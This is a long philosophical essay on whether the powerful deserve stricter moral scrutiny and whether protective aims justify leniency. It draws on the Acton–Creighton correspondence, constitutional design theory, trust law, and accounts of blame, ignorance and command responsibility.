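# Whether the Powerful Deserve Stricter Moral Scrutiny, and Whether Protective Aims Earn an Exception

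## The question, and the 1887 exchange that framed it

Political philosophers have long asked whether people who hold great power deserve stricter moral judgment than everyone else. Some writers would treat rulers, senior officials and the heads of large institutions with suspicion from the start. Others think that high office earns the benefit of the doubt, or at least some allowance for the difficulty of the work. The question gets harder when the powerful say they are acting to protect everyone, as governments have long said of their armies and secret services and as companies that build advanced AI systems now say of their research. That claim might entitle them to gentler treatment, make no difference, or give outsiders a reason to look harder.

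The most quoted statement of the suspicious view comes from a private letter about popes. Lord Acton, a liberal and a Roman Catholic, wrote it on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman and professor of church history at Cambridge. Creighton replied four days later, and his reply deserves as much attention as Acton's letter because he conceded some points and held firm on others. Both letters are in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

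### What Acton objected to

Creighton had just published two volumes on the papacy between 1464 and 1518, the period of the Borgias. Acton reviewed them for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited, and warned him that the review was "the work of an enemy", as Andrew Fish recounted in *Acton, Creighton, and Lea* (1947). In his preface Creighton had declined to look down on prominent men from a moral height or to "lavish undiscriminating censure" on anyone. A reviewer in *The Spectator* that June quoted the same passage and did not object to it, but found "an excess of apology" in the chapters that followed.

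Acton's deeper complaint began with the Inquisition, the church courts that tried people for heresy. He wrote that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, from Innocent III to the time of Jan Hus, had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and had used the penalties of death and damnation on everybody who resisted it. He understood Creighton to have called the later medieval papacy tolerant and enlightened, and he thought this was like saying the same of the French Terrorists. A court hangs a man for one proven crime, however good a husband or poet he was, and Acton wanted historians to treat popes the same way.

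Acton then rejected the principle he saw behind Creighton's mildness, that one should judge "Pope and King unlike other men" and presume that they did no wrong. He wrote that any presumption should be against the holders of power, and should grow as their power grows.

A presumption is a rule for deciding while the evidence is incomplete. *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) quotes the general form that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave in 1983: given one fact, proceed as if a second were true, unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe that it is not. A favourable presumption starts from the fact that someone holds high office and presumes that they did nothing wrong. Acton's presumption against power starts from the same fact but counts doubt against the office-holder, and evidence can rebut either presumption.

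The choice of presumption matters where the record is thin. Creighton had to address old charges that Alexander VI, the Borgia pope, poisoned people. According to the reviewer in The Spectator, Creighton dismissed unproved cases as slander, allowed that Alexander had quite possibly used poison, and doubted that many such attempts succeeded. In support, he printed a table of how many cardinals died under four popes. The reviewer calculated a rate of 2.45 under Alexander and 1.8 under the others, or about seven extra deaths, but thought such averages meant nothing. On evidence this weak, a reader who presumes in the pope's favour would acquit him, but a reader who shares Acton's presumption would not.

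Acton's famous reason for his rule is that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". In the sentence before, he gives a less quoted reason, that historical responsibility has to make up for the missing legal responsibility. No court was going to try a reigning pope or queen, so the historian's verdict was the only penalty left. Acton wrote that Creighton would hang an obscure assassin like Ravaillac, who killed Henri IV of France, yet "if what one hears is true", Elizabeth I had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III had ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. Acton condemned both monarchs despite that qualification. His argument from missing legal responsibility weakens wherever a court or a parliament can call the powerful to account, a limit he did not spell out.

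Acton also rejected the plea of a good cause. He argued that historians who lower the standard for rank or genius will end up lowering it for a man's religion, his party or the cause his reputation serves. He went further in a list of maxims, which *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* (1907) prints as a postscript to the letter. Killing from public motives, he wrote, is no better than killing from private ones, and killing from religious motives is the worst of all, because the killer's better side drives him on and hardens him against repentance. His test case was Charles Borromeo, a papal minister whom the Church later made a saint. An Italian government had put a price on the heads of some fugitives, presumably Protestants, and Borromeo wrote that the pope was growing impatient for somebody to collect it.

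### Creighton's answer

Creighton had never quite asserted the rule that Acton attributed to him, and Acton admitted that he did not know whether Creighton was sparing the popes because of their rank, their success or the age they lived in. Creighton replied that he agreed with Acton's principles and wanted only more casuistry, meaning closer attention to the circumstances of each case. Anyone engaged in great affairs, he wrote, occupies a "representative position". He held that wrongdoing on behalf of an institution or an idea is still wrongdoing, but that it is harder to prove, shocks others less and troubles the wrongdoer's conscience less than wrongdoing for oneself. He also held that the forces behind men in power largely determine what they do. He compared a murderer who kills for gain with a careless doctor whose patient would probably have died anyway. Both have killed someone, but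 the doctor's carelessness is hard to prove.

Creighton held this view despite his low opinion of rulers. He thought their morality "almost always lower than the morality of the mass of men" and described them as "sorely tempted by the possession of power". He accepted most of Acton's factual claim but drew the opposite lesson, because he regarded temptation and constraint as grounds for pity. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), a critique of historians who judge the past by the present, Herbert Butterfield noticed the same gap in Acton's argument, that the maxim about corruption might excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him.

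Creighton's defence of the persecutors is the part of his reply that bears on protective aims. He argued that societies make the laws they think necessary to preserve themselves. England once hanged sheep stealers because people thought sheep stealing had to be put down severely, and medieval Christians saw heresy as a similar menace. In his view, men who conscientiously believed this may have made an intellectual mistake without committing a moral crime.

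Inquisitors of that kind were safety-motivated actors, meaning people who seek or use power with the stated aim of preventing a grave harm to others. The definition applies whether or not the stated aim is their real one. A safety exception is the claim that such people deserve more lenient judgment, or more freedom to act, than equally powerful people without that aim. Creighton came close to granting them lenient judgment, but in the same letter he called a clear and definite ideal of society dangerous to those who hold it, and said the Inquisition resulted from the Church's own ideal.

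Creighton backed down on one pope, Sixtus IV, who had authorised the Spanish Inquisition. Acton held that whoever authorises a crime shares its guilt. Creighton first explained the authorisation as official routine, which Sixtus could have refused only by announcing a new principle. He then wrote that Acton was right and that the pope's responsibility was graver than Creighton had admitted, adding, "I think he knew better." He could concede this without giving up his general view, because if the persecutor's excuse is honest error, a persecutor who knew better has no excuse. Brian Young, in *'A dreary record of wickedness'*, sides with Creighton and applies a similar test to the imperialist Cecil Rhodes and to John C. Calhoun, the American defender of slavery. Contemporaries of both men openly criticised their treatment of the people they claimed to be racially superior to, which puts Rhodes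 and Calhoun among Creighton's graver cases.

Both men later moderated their positions. Fish reports that Creighton, in a paper on historical ethics published after his death, wrote that proven murder is beyond forgiveness and that a flimsy appearance of legality only makes it worse. Shortly before he died, Acton told his son to allow for human weakness and not to judge others rashly, as he himself had done.

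### Five things that "more scrutiny" can mean

One problem with the exchange is that it mixes several claims, as people still do when they ask for the powerful to face more scrutiny. Power here means the capacity to affect other people's important interests, whether or not the holder uses it and whether or not it is lawful. Acton meant something about as broad, since he included great men who had influence but no authority. Heightened scrutiny, strictly, means examining someone's conduct more closely than other people's, and it does not by itself imply guilt. But those who call for it often want other things too.

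Suppose a clerk in a benefits office and the minister in charge of benefits each learn from a message that they have entered a wrong figure in a payment table, and each quietly deletes the message.

| Claim about the powerful | What it would mean in this case |
| --- | --- |
| More investigation | Auditors go through the minister's files every year, and the clerk's only after a complaint. |
| A lower bar of proof | If nobody can establish who deleted a message, the gap in the record counts against the minister but not against the clerk. |
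| A stricter standard of conduct | The minister must report the error to parliament. The clerk need only tell a supervisor. |
| More blame for the same act | Both hid the same error for the same reason, and the minister deserves more blame for it. |
| Tighter institutional limits | The minister cannot change the table without outside approval, and has no means of deleting messages. |

One can accept some of these and reject others. A defence lawyer might welcome the audits, the duty to tell parliament and the locked archive, and still insist that a tribunal needs as much proof against a minister as against a clerk. Someone who thinks the minister and the clerk acted from the same fear of embarrassment can deny that the minister is more to blame and still support everything else in the table. The limits make sense even for a minister everybody trusts, because they apply before anyone has done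 anything wrong.

Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for a wrong, as distinct from how bad the wrong or its effects were. The minister's wrong figure may cut the income of a hundred thousand households, and the clerk's may cut the income of a dozen, but that difference doesn't determine who is more culpable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry illustrates the distinction with someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person may deserve no blame for the explosion.

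Sorted this way, the 1887 dispute was mainly about how much proof to require and how much to blame the guilty. Acton wanted more investigation, and told historians to read private letters and expect the best reputations to suffer. Creighton had no objection to saying what the popes did. They nearly agreed on the standard of conduct, since Acton said he was appealing to the common moral code, "even the vulgar" one, and Creighton accepted that an official's wrong is still a wrong. Neither letter proposed institutional limits. Acton's maxim about corruption supports his position on proof but not on blame. If power makes wrongdoing more common, a powerful suspect is more likely to be guilty than an ordinary one when little else is known, which is a reason for Acton's presumption against the powerful. It isn't a reason to blame the guilty more, and Creighton took power's corrupting effect as a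 reason to blame them less.

American courts today apply a version of the favourable presumption called the presumption of regularity. Judges trust that the government is acting in good faith when it explains a decision, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025), and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2025) notes that a challenger needs strong evidence of impropriety to overcome the presumption. In 2026 the Supreme Court considered, in *Trump v. Cook*, how far judges may examine a president's stated reasons for removing a governor of the Federal Reserve. The majority wrote that its review was deferential but that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* treats the ruling as a rejection of the presumption for the president's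 reasons in that case, but grants that one can also read it as just a demanding test of what counts as cause for removal. Acton went further than either reading, because he would never have granted the presumption to anybody with that much power. The lower-court judges who have withdrawn it say that one administration forfeited it by misconduct.

### Where the positions part

Much of the later disagreement concerns four points, and the first is whether power changes behaviour. Acton and Creighton both believed that rulers behave worse than other people, but this could be because office corrupts people, attracts bad ones, or only removes restraints. Butterfield leaned towards the last explanation when he wrote about Napoleon, whom no law, police or fear of disapproval held back. He wrote that people who live under those restraints do not know that they would have behaved better than Napoleon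 without them. If he was right, the remedy is to restore restraints, and choosing rulers of better character will help less than people expect.

The positions also differ over whether outsiders can know a powerful person's motives. The Inquisition gives reason to doubt it, since three experts with centuries of documents could not agree on what the persecutors believed they were doing. Henry Charles Lea, the American historian who wrote the standard history of the Inquisition in Acton's day, held that firm believers in a single path to salvation would see burning heretics as mercy. By 1895, as Fish describes, Creighton had concluded that the Church persecuted for political ends and that the persecutors felt the contradiction with their faith. Acton thought it absurd to suppose that godly men had run such an institution for the good of its victims. People judging a living official can ask questions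 but will seldom have the official's private letters.

Philosophers also disagree about whether motives should count at all, even when they are known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P. F. Strawson argued that blame is largely a response to the quality of other people's will towards us. If so, a sincere wish to protect others should affect how much blame a person deserves. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart defended an older view that treats blame as an incentive for future conduct. On that view, a good motive matters only if it changes what blaming would achieve. Motives may not matter at all to someone designing institutional limits, because the next holder of the office could have different ones.

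The last consideration is how scrutiny affects the people under it. Creighton had once heard the politician John Bright say that the people would hang every statesman if they knew what statesmen were like, and he asked Acton whether hanging them all would mend matters. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program raises a practical version of this objection, saying that the presumption of regularity keeps small errors from paralysing the executive. The opposing hope is that officials will write better letters if they expect somebody to read them. Butterfield dismissed moral verdicts on the past as the most useless form of reflection. That may be fair to historians, but verdicts on the living can still change what the powerful do next and how carefully they hide it.

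## The case for presuming against those who hold power

Acton wanted historians to presume against rulers after the fact. About a century and a half earlier, the philosopher David Hume's essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) defended a similar rule for people who design governments. They should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest, and arrange offices so that even a knave gains by serving the public. Otherwise, according to the political writers Hume cites, citizens have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which is no security at all.

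Hume found it "somewhat strange" that the maxim that every man should be supposed a knave could be true in politics and false in fact, and he explained it by the way people behave in groups. Honour restrains a man who acts alone, but a man who acts for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to despise what his opponents say. An assembly also decides by majority, so it acts selfishly whenever self-interest moves more than half its members, even if the rest are public-spirited. This explanation fits a cabinet or a church hierarchy better than a lone king. Hume took it as a reason for checks. Creighton made a similar point about people who act for institutions, but used it to argue for leniency.

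In *The Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison turned the maxim into a plan while arguing for the new American constitution. He wanted each department of government to have the constitutional means, and its members the personal motives, to resist encroachment by the others. Senators, for example, would guard the Senate's powers partly because their own importance depends on those powers. Madison wrote that angels would need no government, and that if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. His plan doesn't depend on officials being worse than anybody else.

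The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham relied more on outsiders. He "spun out massive constitutional codes", as Robert Goodin put it in *On Constitutional Design* (1997), and filled them with what he called securities against misrule. The most important was publicity. Officials would work in the open, and newspapers and ordinary citizens would judge them. Bentham accepted that this was a system of distrust, and thought it right to distrust people with great authority and great temptations to abuse it.

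### Planning for someone worse than average

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book on constitutional rules, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explain why treating officials as knaves need not be unfair, even if most of them are not. Someone who wants a house built asks about builders' reputations and avoids any who seem likely to cheat. They may still pay a lawyer to write a contract that treats the builder they trust as a rogue, because the contract exists for the case in which he is one. This doesn't accuse the builder of anything. Whether the contract is worth the lawyer's fee is a separate question that depends partly on how common rogues are.

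Brennan and Buchanan also argued that people who plan for the average official will choose rules that are too weak. Suppose the harm a ruler does is the square of the ruler's badness. A country certain to get a ruler of badness 5 will suffer 25 units of harm. A second country has an even chance of a ruler of badness 0, who does no harm, or badness 10, who does 100 units. Its average ruler is just as bad, but its expected harm is 50 units, because the bad ruler does 75 units more harm than the middling one and the good ruler does only 25 less.

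Brennan and Buchanan derived the same two-to-one ratio from an example in which half of all monopolists charge the profit-maximising price and the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. The best prediction of a monopolist's price is then halfway between the two. But with straight-line demand, the loss to society grows with the square of the missing output, so an estimate based on the halfway price gives only half the actual loss.

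Brennan and Buchanan asked only for a bias towards the worst case, though people sometimes summarise this argument as advice to design for the worst ruler. In the second country, the single ruler who would do the expected 50 units of harm has a badness of about 7, on a scale where the worst is 10. Suppose a rule stops any ruler from behaving worse than badness 6, but loses 15 units of benefit because it also blocks some useful actions. A designer who allows for both possible rulers will accept this rule because it cuts expected harm from 50 to 18. Planning for a ruler of badness 5 would lead the designer to reject it, since it would never stop that ruler from doing anything.

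The argument depends on harm rising with the square of badness. If harm rose in proportion to badness, both countries would expect the same harm and planning for the average would be fine. Brennan and Buchanan derived their curve from the demand for goods and didn't measure it for rulers. The scale also leaves out rulers who do a great deal of good, because its best possible score is zero harm. If a gifted ruler with few constraints might prevent a disaster, constraining that ruler could result in harm far greater than 15. Brennan and Buchanan accepted that strict rules, such as a balanced-budget amendment, sometimes block well-meant actions, but they held that bad officials do more harm than good officials do good.

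According to *Virtue and Self-Interest*, many analysts now assume that officials are self-interested both when explaining how constitutions work and when designing them. This makes it easy to forget that Brennan and Buchanan defended the assumption mainly as a tool for design. Designing a constitution to guard against self-interested officials doesn't show that officials are self-interested, just as drafting a contract to guard against a dishonest builder doesn't show that the builder is dishonest.

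### High stakes and high base rates

There are two grounds for suspecting the powerful, and they justify different things. One is that the powerful can do more damage. Suppose a parish treasurer and a finance minister each have a 1% chance of stealing, but the treasurer could take 1,000 and the minister 1,000,000. Auditing either one costs 500 and prevents half of the loss.

| | Treasurer | Minister |
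| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible loss | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected saving from the audit | 5 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the audit | 500 | 500 |

When each official is 99% likely to be honest, an audit is worth its cost whenever the possible loss exceeds 100,000, and only the minister's audit meets that test. The auditors need not think worse of the minister than of the treasurer, since both are equally likely to be honest. The minister has no more reason to feel insulted than an airline pilot who has to pass more medical checks than a cyclist.

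The other ground is that the powerful may be guilty more often. Suppose an unexplained payment is ten times more likely if a person is guilty than if they are innocent. For someone with a 1% prior chance of guilt, the payment raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of about 9%. For someone who started at 5%, it raises the odds from 5:95 to 50:95, or about 34%. The same payment is therefore much more incriminating for someone from a group with a higher rate of guilt. Acton needed this ground because the damage a pope could do doesn't make it more likely that he poisoned a particular cardinal.

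Even so, 34% is well short of an even chance. For evidence this strong to make guilt more likely than innocence, about one in eleven people in the suspect's position would have to be guilty of the wrong in question. That may be true of small abuses such as favouring friends for jobs, but it is harder to believe that one in eleven committed murder, even among Renaissance popes.

Brennan and Buchanan gave a reason to expect a higher base rate without relying on Acton's claim that power corrupts, which they set aside as psychology. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the people who intended to exploit it most fully would be among the highest bidders. They argued that political office similarly attracts the people who value power most, and that people with milder public-spirited motives may not care enough to compete. This is a reasonable guess about offices that people compete for, but it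 doesn't obviously apply to offices that people inherit or take on reluctantly. People who strongly want power may also want it for good ends.

Evidence may also mean something different when the suspect is powerful. Prominent people have enemies who invent accusations, as Creighton suspected in Alexander VI's case. Suppose that, because of false accusations, the evidence against a powerful person is only twice as likely if they are guilty as if they are innocent. A 5% starting chance of guilt then rises to about 10%, almost the same as the ordinary person's 9%, so the presumption makes hardly any difference. But powerful people can also destroy records and frighten witnesses, so a lack of evidence does less to clear them. Anyone who applies Acton's rule has to consider both effects, and a historian with a partial archive may not know which is larger.

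### Trustees who deal with themselves

Private law already contains a limited presumption against power. A trustee controls property for someone else's benefit, and a beneficiary who complains about an ordinary decision usually has to show what was wrong with it. But if the trustee buys property from the beneficiary, the trustee has to prove that the deal was fair and that the beneficiary knew everything relevant. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, treats directors similarly. Its courts normally presume that directors acted in good faith, but directors who stand on both sides of a deal must generally prove that it was fair.

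The traditional rule is stricter still for a trustee who sells trust property to himself. The beneficiary can usually cancel the sale even if the price was fair, unless the beneficiary agreed to it or a court approved it. In the English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child, so the child's trustee took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not find that the trustee had committed fraud, but made him hand over the lease because he worried about what other trustees would do if this one kept it.

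These rules are narrower than the presumption Acton wanted. The burden of proof shifts to the trustee because he has both power over someone else's property and a personal interest in the deal, and he keeps the benefit of the doubt on other matters. The shift is also practical because the trustee knows how he set the price and has the papers. If he can't prove that the deal was fair, he loses it or has to pay back his gains, but he doesn't go to prison. The law presumes against powerful people much more readily when a mistake would make them lose money or a bargain than when it would lead to a criminal conviction.

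### Precautions that make things worse

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, thinks that constitutions built on suspicion of the powerful address only some of the risks. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, he compared them to precautionary rules for new technologies, which put the burden of uncertainty on whoever proposes something potentially unsafe. He saw the appeal of this approach, and *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens* (Vermeule and Adriaan Lanni, 2013) explained the main institutions of Athenian democracy as safeguards against the worst political outcomes. But leaving things as they are can also be dangerous, and in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* Vermeule collected cases in which a precaution against one danger increased another.

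One case concerns recess appointments, which allow an American president to fill a vacancy without the Senate's approval while the Senate is away. A federal appeals court read this power narrowly to stop presidents from bypassing the Senate. At the time, Senate rules effectively required sixty of a hundred votes to approve a nominee. Limiting the president therefore gave more power to a minority of senators, who could keep an office empty even when Congress had ordered the president to fill it.

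A precaution can also cause the danger it was meant to prevent. Opponents of the American constitution feared that a national government would keep a standing army. Alexander Hamilton answered that without a union the states would arm against one another, and each would end up with an army and something closer to a monarch. Vermeule suggests that a modern constitution with many vetoes might block reform for so long that the public welcomes a dictator who promises to remove them. Much of the evidence comes from Latin America, and he acknowledges that it is contested. The political scientist José Antonio Cheibub has argued that unstable countries are more likely to choose presidential systems.

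Other precautions fail when people need them most. One legal doctrine requires presidents to have clear authority from Congress for emergency measures, but Vermeule writes that judges in a crisis have often found "clear" authority in vague statutes. The argument from stakes can even help the powerful. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a plurality of the Supreme Court accepted that the presumption might favor the government over a man it was detaining, who would then have to disprove its evidence that he was an enemy combatant. Vermeule connects this to the serious harm that could result from releasing a real enemy by mistake.

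Hume saw that limiting one power can enlarge another. He thought the House of Commons could have taken the Crown's powers by attaching conditions to every grant of money. He believed it held back because many members wanted the offices the Crown could give them. The opposition called this influence corruption, but Hume thought some of it was necessary to keep the constitution balanced. He criticised the opposition for denying that the Crown could ever have too little influence.

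Vermeule thinks constitution-makers should weigh every risk, including the abuse of power, without favouring precaution in advance. Since officials can misuse any power worth giving them, he concludes that the best achievable amount of abuse is above zero. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of his work, describes this as a fundamental shift away from Madison's ideas, though Vermeule counts the *Federalist Papers* as support. Both readings have some basis, because the papers argued for both a stronger national government and checks inside it.

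Brennan and Buchanan could accept much of this critique. They took into account what is lost when actions are blocked, and they leaned towards the worst case because the harms they weighed rise faster than badness. The remaining dispute is over who should weigh the harms. Officials who estimate the danger of their own powers have an obvious interest in a low estimate, and a standing presumption against them might correct for it. Vermeule replies that biases appear on every side, so correcting for one can make the overall result worse. This is a good reply when a president and a Senate minority are competing for the same power, since neither is neutral. It is weaker when only the official has the relevant information, because outsiders can't weigh risks they don't know about.

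Vermeule's examples are also mostly about armies, appointments and emergency powers, where a limit stops somebody from acting. An audit or a duty to disclose usually leaves the official free to act. It takes time and can make people timid, but it is unlikely to leave an office empty or a country undefended. His critique is therefore a stronger objection to tight institutional limits than to closer investigation.

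### Whether rules for knaves produce knaves

The philosopher Philip Pettit worried about how rules based on suspicion affect people who were already behaving well. As Dennis Coates (1998) summarised the argument in a review of *The Theory of Institutional Design*, many people comply out of habit and never think about the alternative. When they hear about tough new penalties for slackers, they notice that slacking has benefits, and some begin to weigh them against the risks. Pettit accepted that this was an empirical claim, but thought the possibility was enough to reject rules designed around offenders. He preferred to start with measures that support people who already comply, and to add heavier sanctions only if those fail.

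In *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, Goodin agreed with Hume that enforcement increases compliance if good people stay good even when rules are enforced. He then asked how much enforcement would have to damage private virtue before simply trusting people worked better.

Suppose that of 100 officials, 90 comply from habit and 10 will cheat if they can. Enforcement that stops half of all would-be cheats reduces the number who cheat from 10 to 5. But if the new rules also turn 10 of the honest officials into would-be cheats, there are now 20, and 10 of them still cheat, as many as before the rules. If more than 10 turn, the rules increase cheating. If enforcement stops nine would-be cheats in ten, however, all 90 honest officials would have to turn before the rules did no good. Pettit's worry is therefore most serious where enforcement is weak, because weakly enforced rules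 can offend honest people without stopping many dishonest ones.

Brennan and Buchanan thought that strict rules could help virtue survive. They described people who care a little about others but don't want to be exploited. In one of their examples, such people cooperate only if they expect at least nine in ten of those they deal with to do the same, and below that level everyone behaves selfishly in self-defence. They called public-spirited motives "delicate flowers" that may need institutions which don't depend on them. An honest minister might welcome strict expenses rules for this reason, because they stop her colleagues from enriching themselves while she pays her own way.

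Pettit's habitual compliers and Brennan and Buchanan's wary cooperators probably both exist, and the same rule could put off the first group and reassure the second. The numbers above also cover only cheating, which auditors can find. Much of what people want from those in power is harder to check, such as giving frank advice or raising problems nobody else has noticed. If suspicion makes officials do less of this, as some experiments on distrust and effort suggest it might, auditors will not detect the loss.

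## Whether power makes the same wrong more blameworthy

Powerful people may be more likely to do wrong and able to do more damage, but neither point shows that they deserve more blame than an ordinary person for the same wrong. If the minister who deleted the message about a wrong benefits figure is more to blame than the clerk who did the same, something else about her position must explain why.

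There are four usual explanations for why a powerful person would be more blameworthy for the same wrong. She could more easily have done the right thing, she could more easily have found out what she was doing, she had accepted a public trust, and she knew that her choice would affect a great many people. All four are true of many powerful people, but not all, and some are true of people with hardly any power.

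### Easier alternatives

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, compare two friends who promise to meet you at the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has depression and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Both knew they ought to go, and both would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars, so both had enough control to be responsible. Coates and Swenson think Thomas deserves more blame because going was less difficult for him. They measure difficulty by how much the circumstances would have to change before the person, reasoning in the same way, acted on a good reason to do otherwise. Thomas might have gone if there had been something less appealing to watch, while Marcia would have needed something like a fire to get her out.

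Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, agrees that blame depends partly on difficulty, and also counts the sacrifice that doing right would require. She doubts that any measure of how people respond to reasons, including Coates and Swenson's, can fully capture difficulty. These accounts are not about power, but they apply easily to it. Suppose the clerk's manager has threatened to dismiss anyone who reports an error, and the clerk has one month's rent in the bank. The minister has a much weaker excuse, because she risks only a bad week in the newspapers and has staff who would draft the correction for her.

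Power doesn't always make the right choice easy, though. In another government the same admission might end a career that took the minister thirty years to build, while the clerk would get a reprimand. Whether this makes her less blameworthy depends on why difficulty matters. Hartford (2022) argues that difficulty reduces blame only to the extent that it casts doubt on whether the person cared too little. A minister who finds it painful to risk her office for the sake of people on benefits may care more about the office than about them, in which case the pain doesn't excuse her.

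Coates and Swenson also offer a way to decide whether corruption by power excuses the corrupted, a question Acton left open. They describe a racist who has indulged hateful thoughts for so long that he can no longer recognise reasons to respect people of other races. He remains largely responsible, because he impaired his own judgment through choices he made when it was still good. The same would be true of a president who spent ten years dismissing everyone who disagreed with him, at least if he could have foreseen the effect on his judgment.

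*Moral ignorance and blameworthiness* (Mason, 2015) discusses JoJo, a dictator's son invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo's father brought him up to admire cruelty, so he never had good judgment to lose. He could have as much power as the president and still deserve less blame.

### Ignorance that people choose

The clerk and the minister both knew about the error, but powerful people often say that they had no idea. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams calls some of this "affected ignorance", which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. One of her examples is the head of an investment bank who insists on not being told how it makes its profits. Another is a mother who doesn't ask how her son can afford expensive presents, so the fault isn't limited to powerful people. Mason adds a newspaper editor who wants the story and doesn't want to hear whether his reporters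 are hacking phones, though he knows that they are.

The editor could find out by asking one question, whereas a junior reporter who asked it might get no answer or lose her job. The editor can also make sure nobody tells him. Hormio's *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* explores how an organisation's practices affect what its members know about the results of their actions. The people at the top usually have the most say over those practices.

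Some philosophers think ignorance excuses far more than this. Gideon Rosen accepts that people have duties to inform themselves, such as taking advice before launching a war. But he would blame them only if, at some point, they knowingly did what they thought was wrong, and he admits that this undermines much ordinary blame. Alexander Guerrero replies that people have to investigate more carefully when the moral stakes are serious. Mason finds this ambiguous. Rosen too can blame someone who knows the stakes are serious and still doesn't investigate, but someone who doesn't know may have had no way of telling that they needed to take more care.

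This objection to Guerrero is weaker for people in high office. A minister who sends troops abroad or sets payments for a hundred thousand households can hardly fail to notice that mistakes would be serious. Even by Rosen's demanding test, more ministers than clerks should therefore be blameworthy, at least where the ignorance is about facts. But Rosen would excuse a minister who sincerely thought she had taken enough advice.

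A high position can also hide the facts from the person who holds it. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, uses Aristotle as a counterexample to Moody-Adams. Aristotle benefited from slavery, so he had good reason not to look into its morality, but he did so anyway, recognised possible objections, and still concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle couldn't see the wrong as that he refused to. Slavery concealed what enslaved people were capable of, particularly from aristocrats who never worked beside them. A chief executive who hears only good news from subordinates has a milder version of the same problem.

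Benson, however, finds it much harder to believe that a slave in that society who grew up accepting slavery was wilfully ignorant. Freedman goes further against the privileged in *Knowing Better*. She argues that ignorance can be culpable without being wilful if the facts are easy to know and people's social position lets them benefit from their ignorance while it harms others. Aristotle's motives would then matter less than how easily he could have learned the truth, which is the point Moody-Adams and Benson dispute.

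In international criminal law, the doctrine of command responsibility can make superiors guilty because of crimes they neither committed nor ordered. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, applies the doctrine to military commanders who knew or should have known about crimes by forces under their control and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This civilian test is close to affected ignorance. The military test is stricter because it also covers commanders who suspected nothing but should have.

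Command responsibility makes it a wrong for superiors to fail to control the people under them. It doesn't make a general who murders a prisoner guiltier than a private who does the same. The difficulty of controlling subordinates can also help excuse a superior. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it was to control troops in a foreign country from a distance.

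### Betraying a trust

Someone who accepts an office normally undertakes to use it for other people. If they misuse it, they break that undertaking as well as doing any other harm. Section 3B1.3 of the U.S. federal sentencing guidelines, set out in the Sentencing Commission's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (2013), adds two levels to the seriousness of an offence if the defendant abused a position of public or private trust in a way that significantly helped them commit or hide it. For a first offender at level 16, this raises the recommended sentence from 21–27 months in prison to 27–33.

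The guideline's official commentary reserves the increase for positions with substantial discretion and little supervision. It covers a bank executive who runs a fraudulent loan scheme but not an ordinary bank teller who steals from the till. The rule was still in force in 2026, when the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit quoted it in *United States v. Villarreal*, a case about fraud and theft from federally funded programmes. In the 2025 fiscal year, judges applied it to only 1,077 of the 61,239 people they sentenced, or 1.8%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments*.

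The details of this rule only partly fit the idea that the law blames powerful people more for the same crime. A bank executive who robs a petrol station gets no increase, because the job didn't help. A demolition expert who uses that skill to break into a safe gets the same two levels, even without power over anybody. The defendant in *United States v. Brack* accepted that the increase can apply to an impostor who merely claims to hold a position of trust. In the cases where the increase applies, the offender exploited an advantage. Sometimes that advantage comes from power, but an impostor's only power comes from the victim's mistake.

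The argument from trust also doesn't apply to some very powerful people. An invading general has promised nothing to the people he rules, and a billionaire may be able to ruin a town without having accepted an office there. A babysitter has only a little power for one evening but has accepted a serious trust, so if betrayal makes a wrong worse, it does so for the babysitter as well.

### Larger effects, and knowing about them

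Knowing about the larger effects of her error might make the minister more culpable, though the effects alone don't. If she knows how many people the figure affects and deletes the message anyway, she is prepared to let a hundred thousand households go short to spare herself embarrassment, while the clerk is prepared to do this to only a dozen.

Bjornsson (2022) defends the view that people are morally blameworthy for something bad when it happens because they responded less well to moral values than the applicable standards require. On this view, how much blame they deserve depends partly on how bad the outcome is. Khoury (2011) thinks outcomes don't affect responsibility, which depends only on a person's mental states at the time, including their motives, what they believed and what they ought to have believed. On both accounts, the minister can be more blameworthy than the clerk because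 she expected to do more harm.

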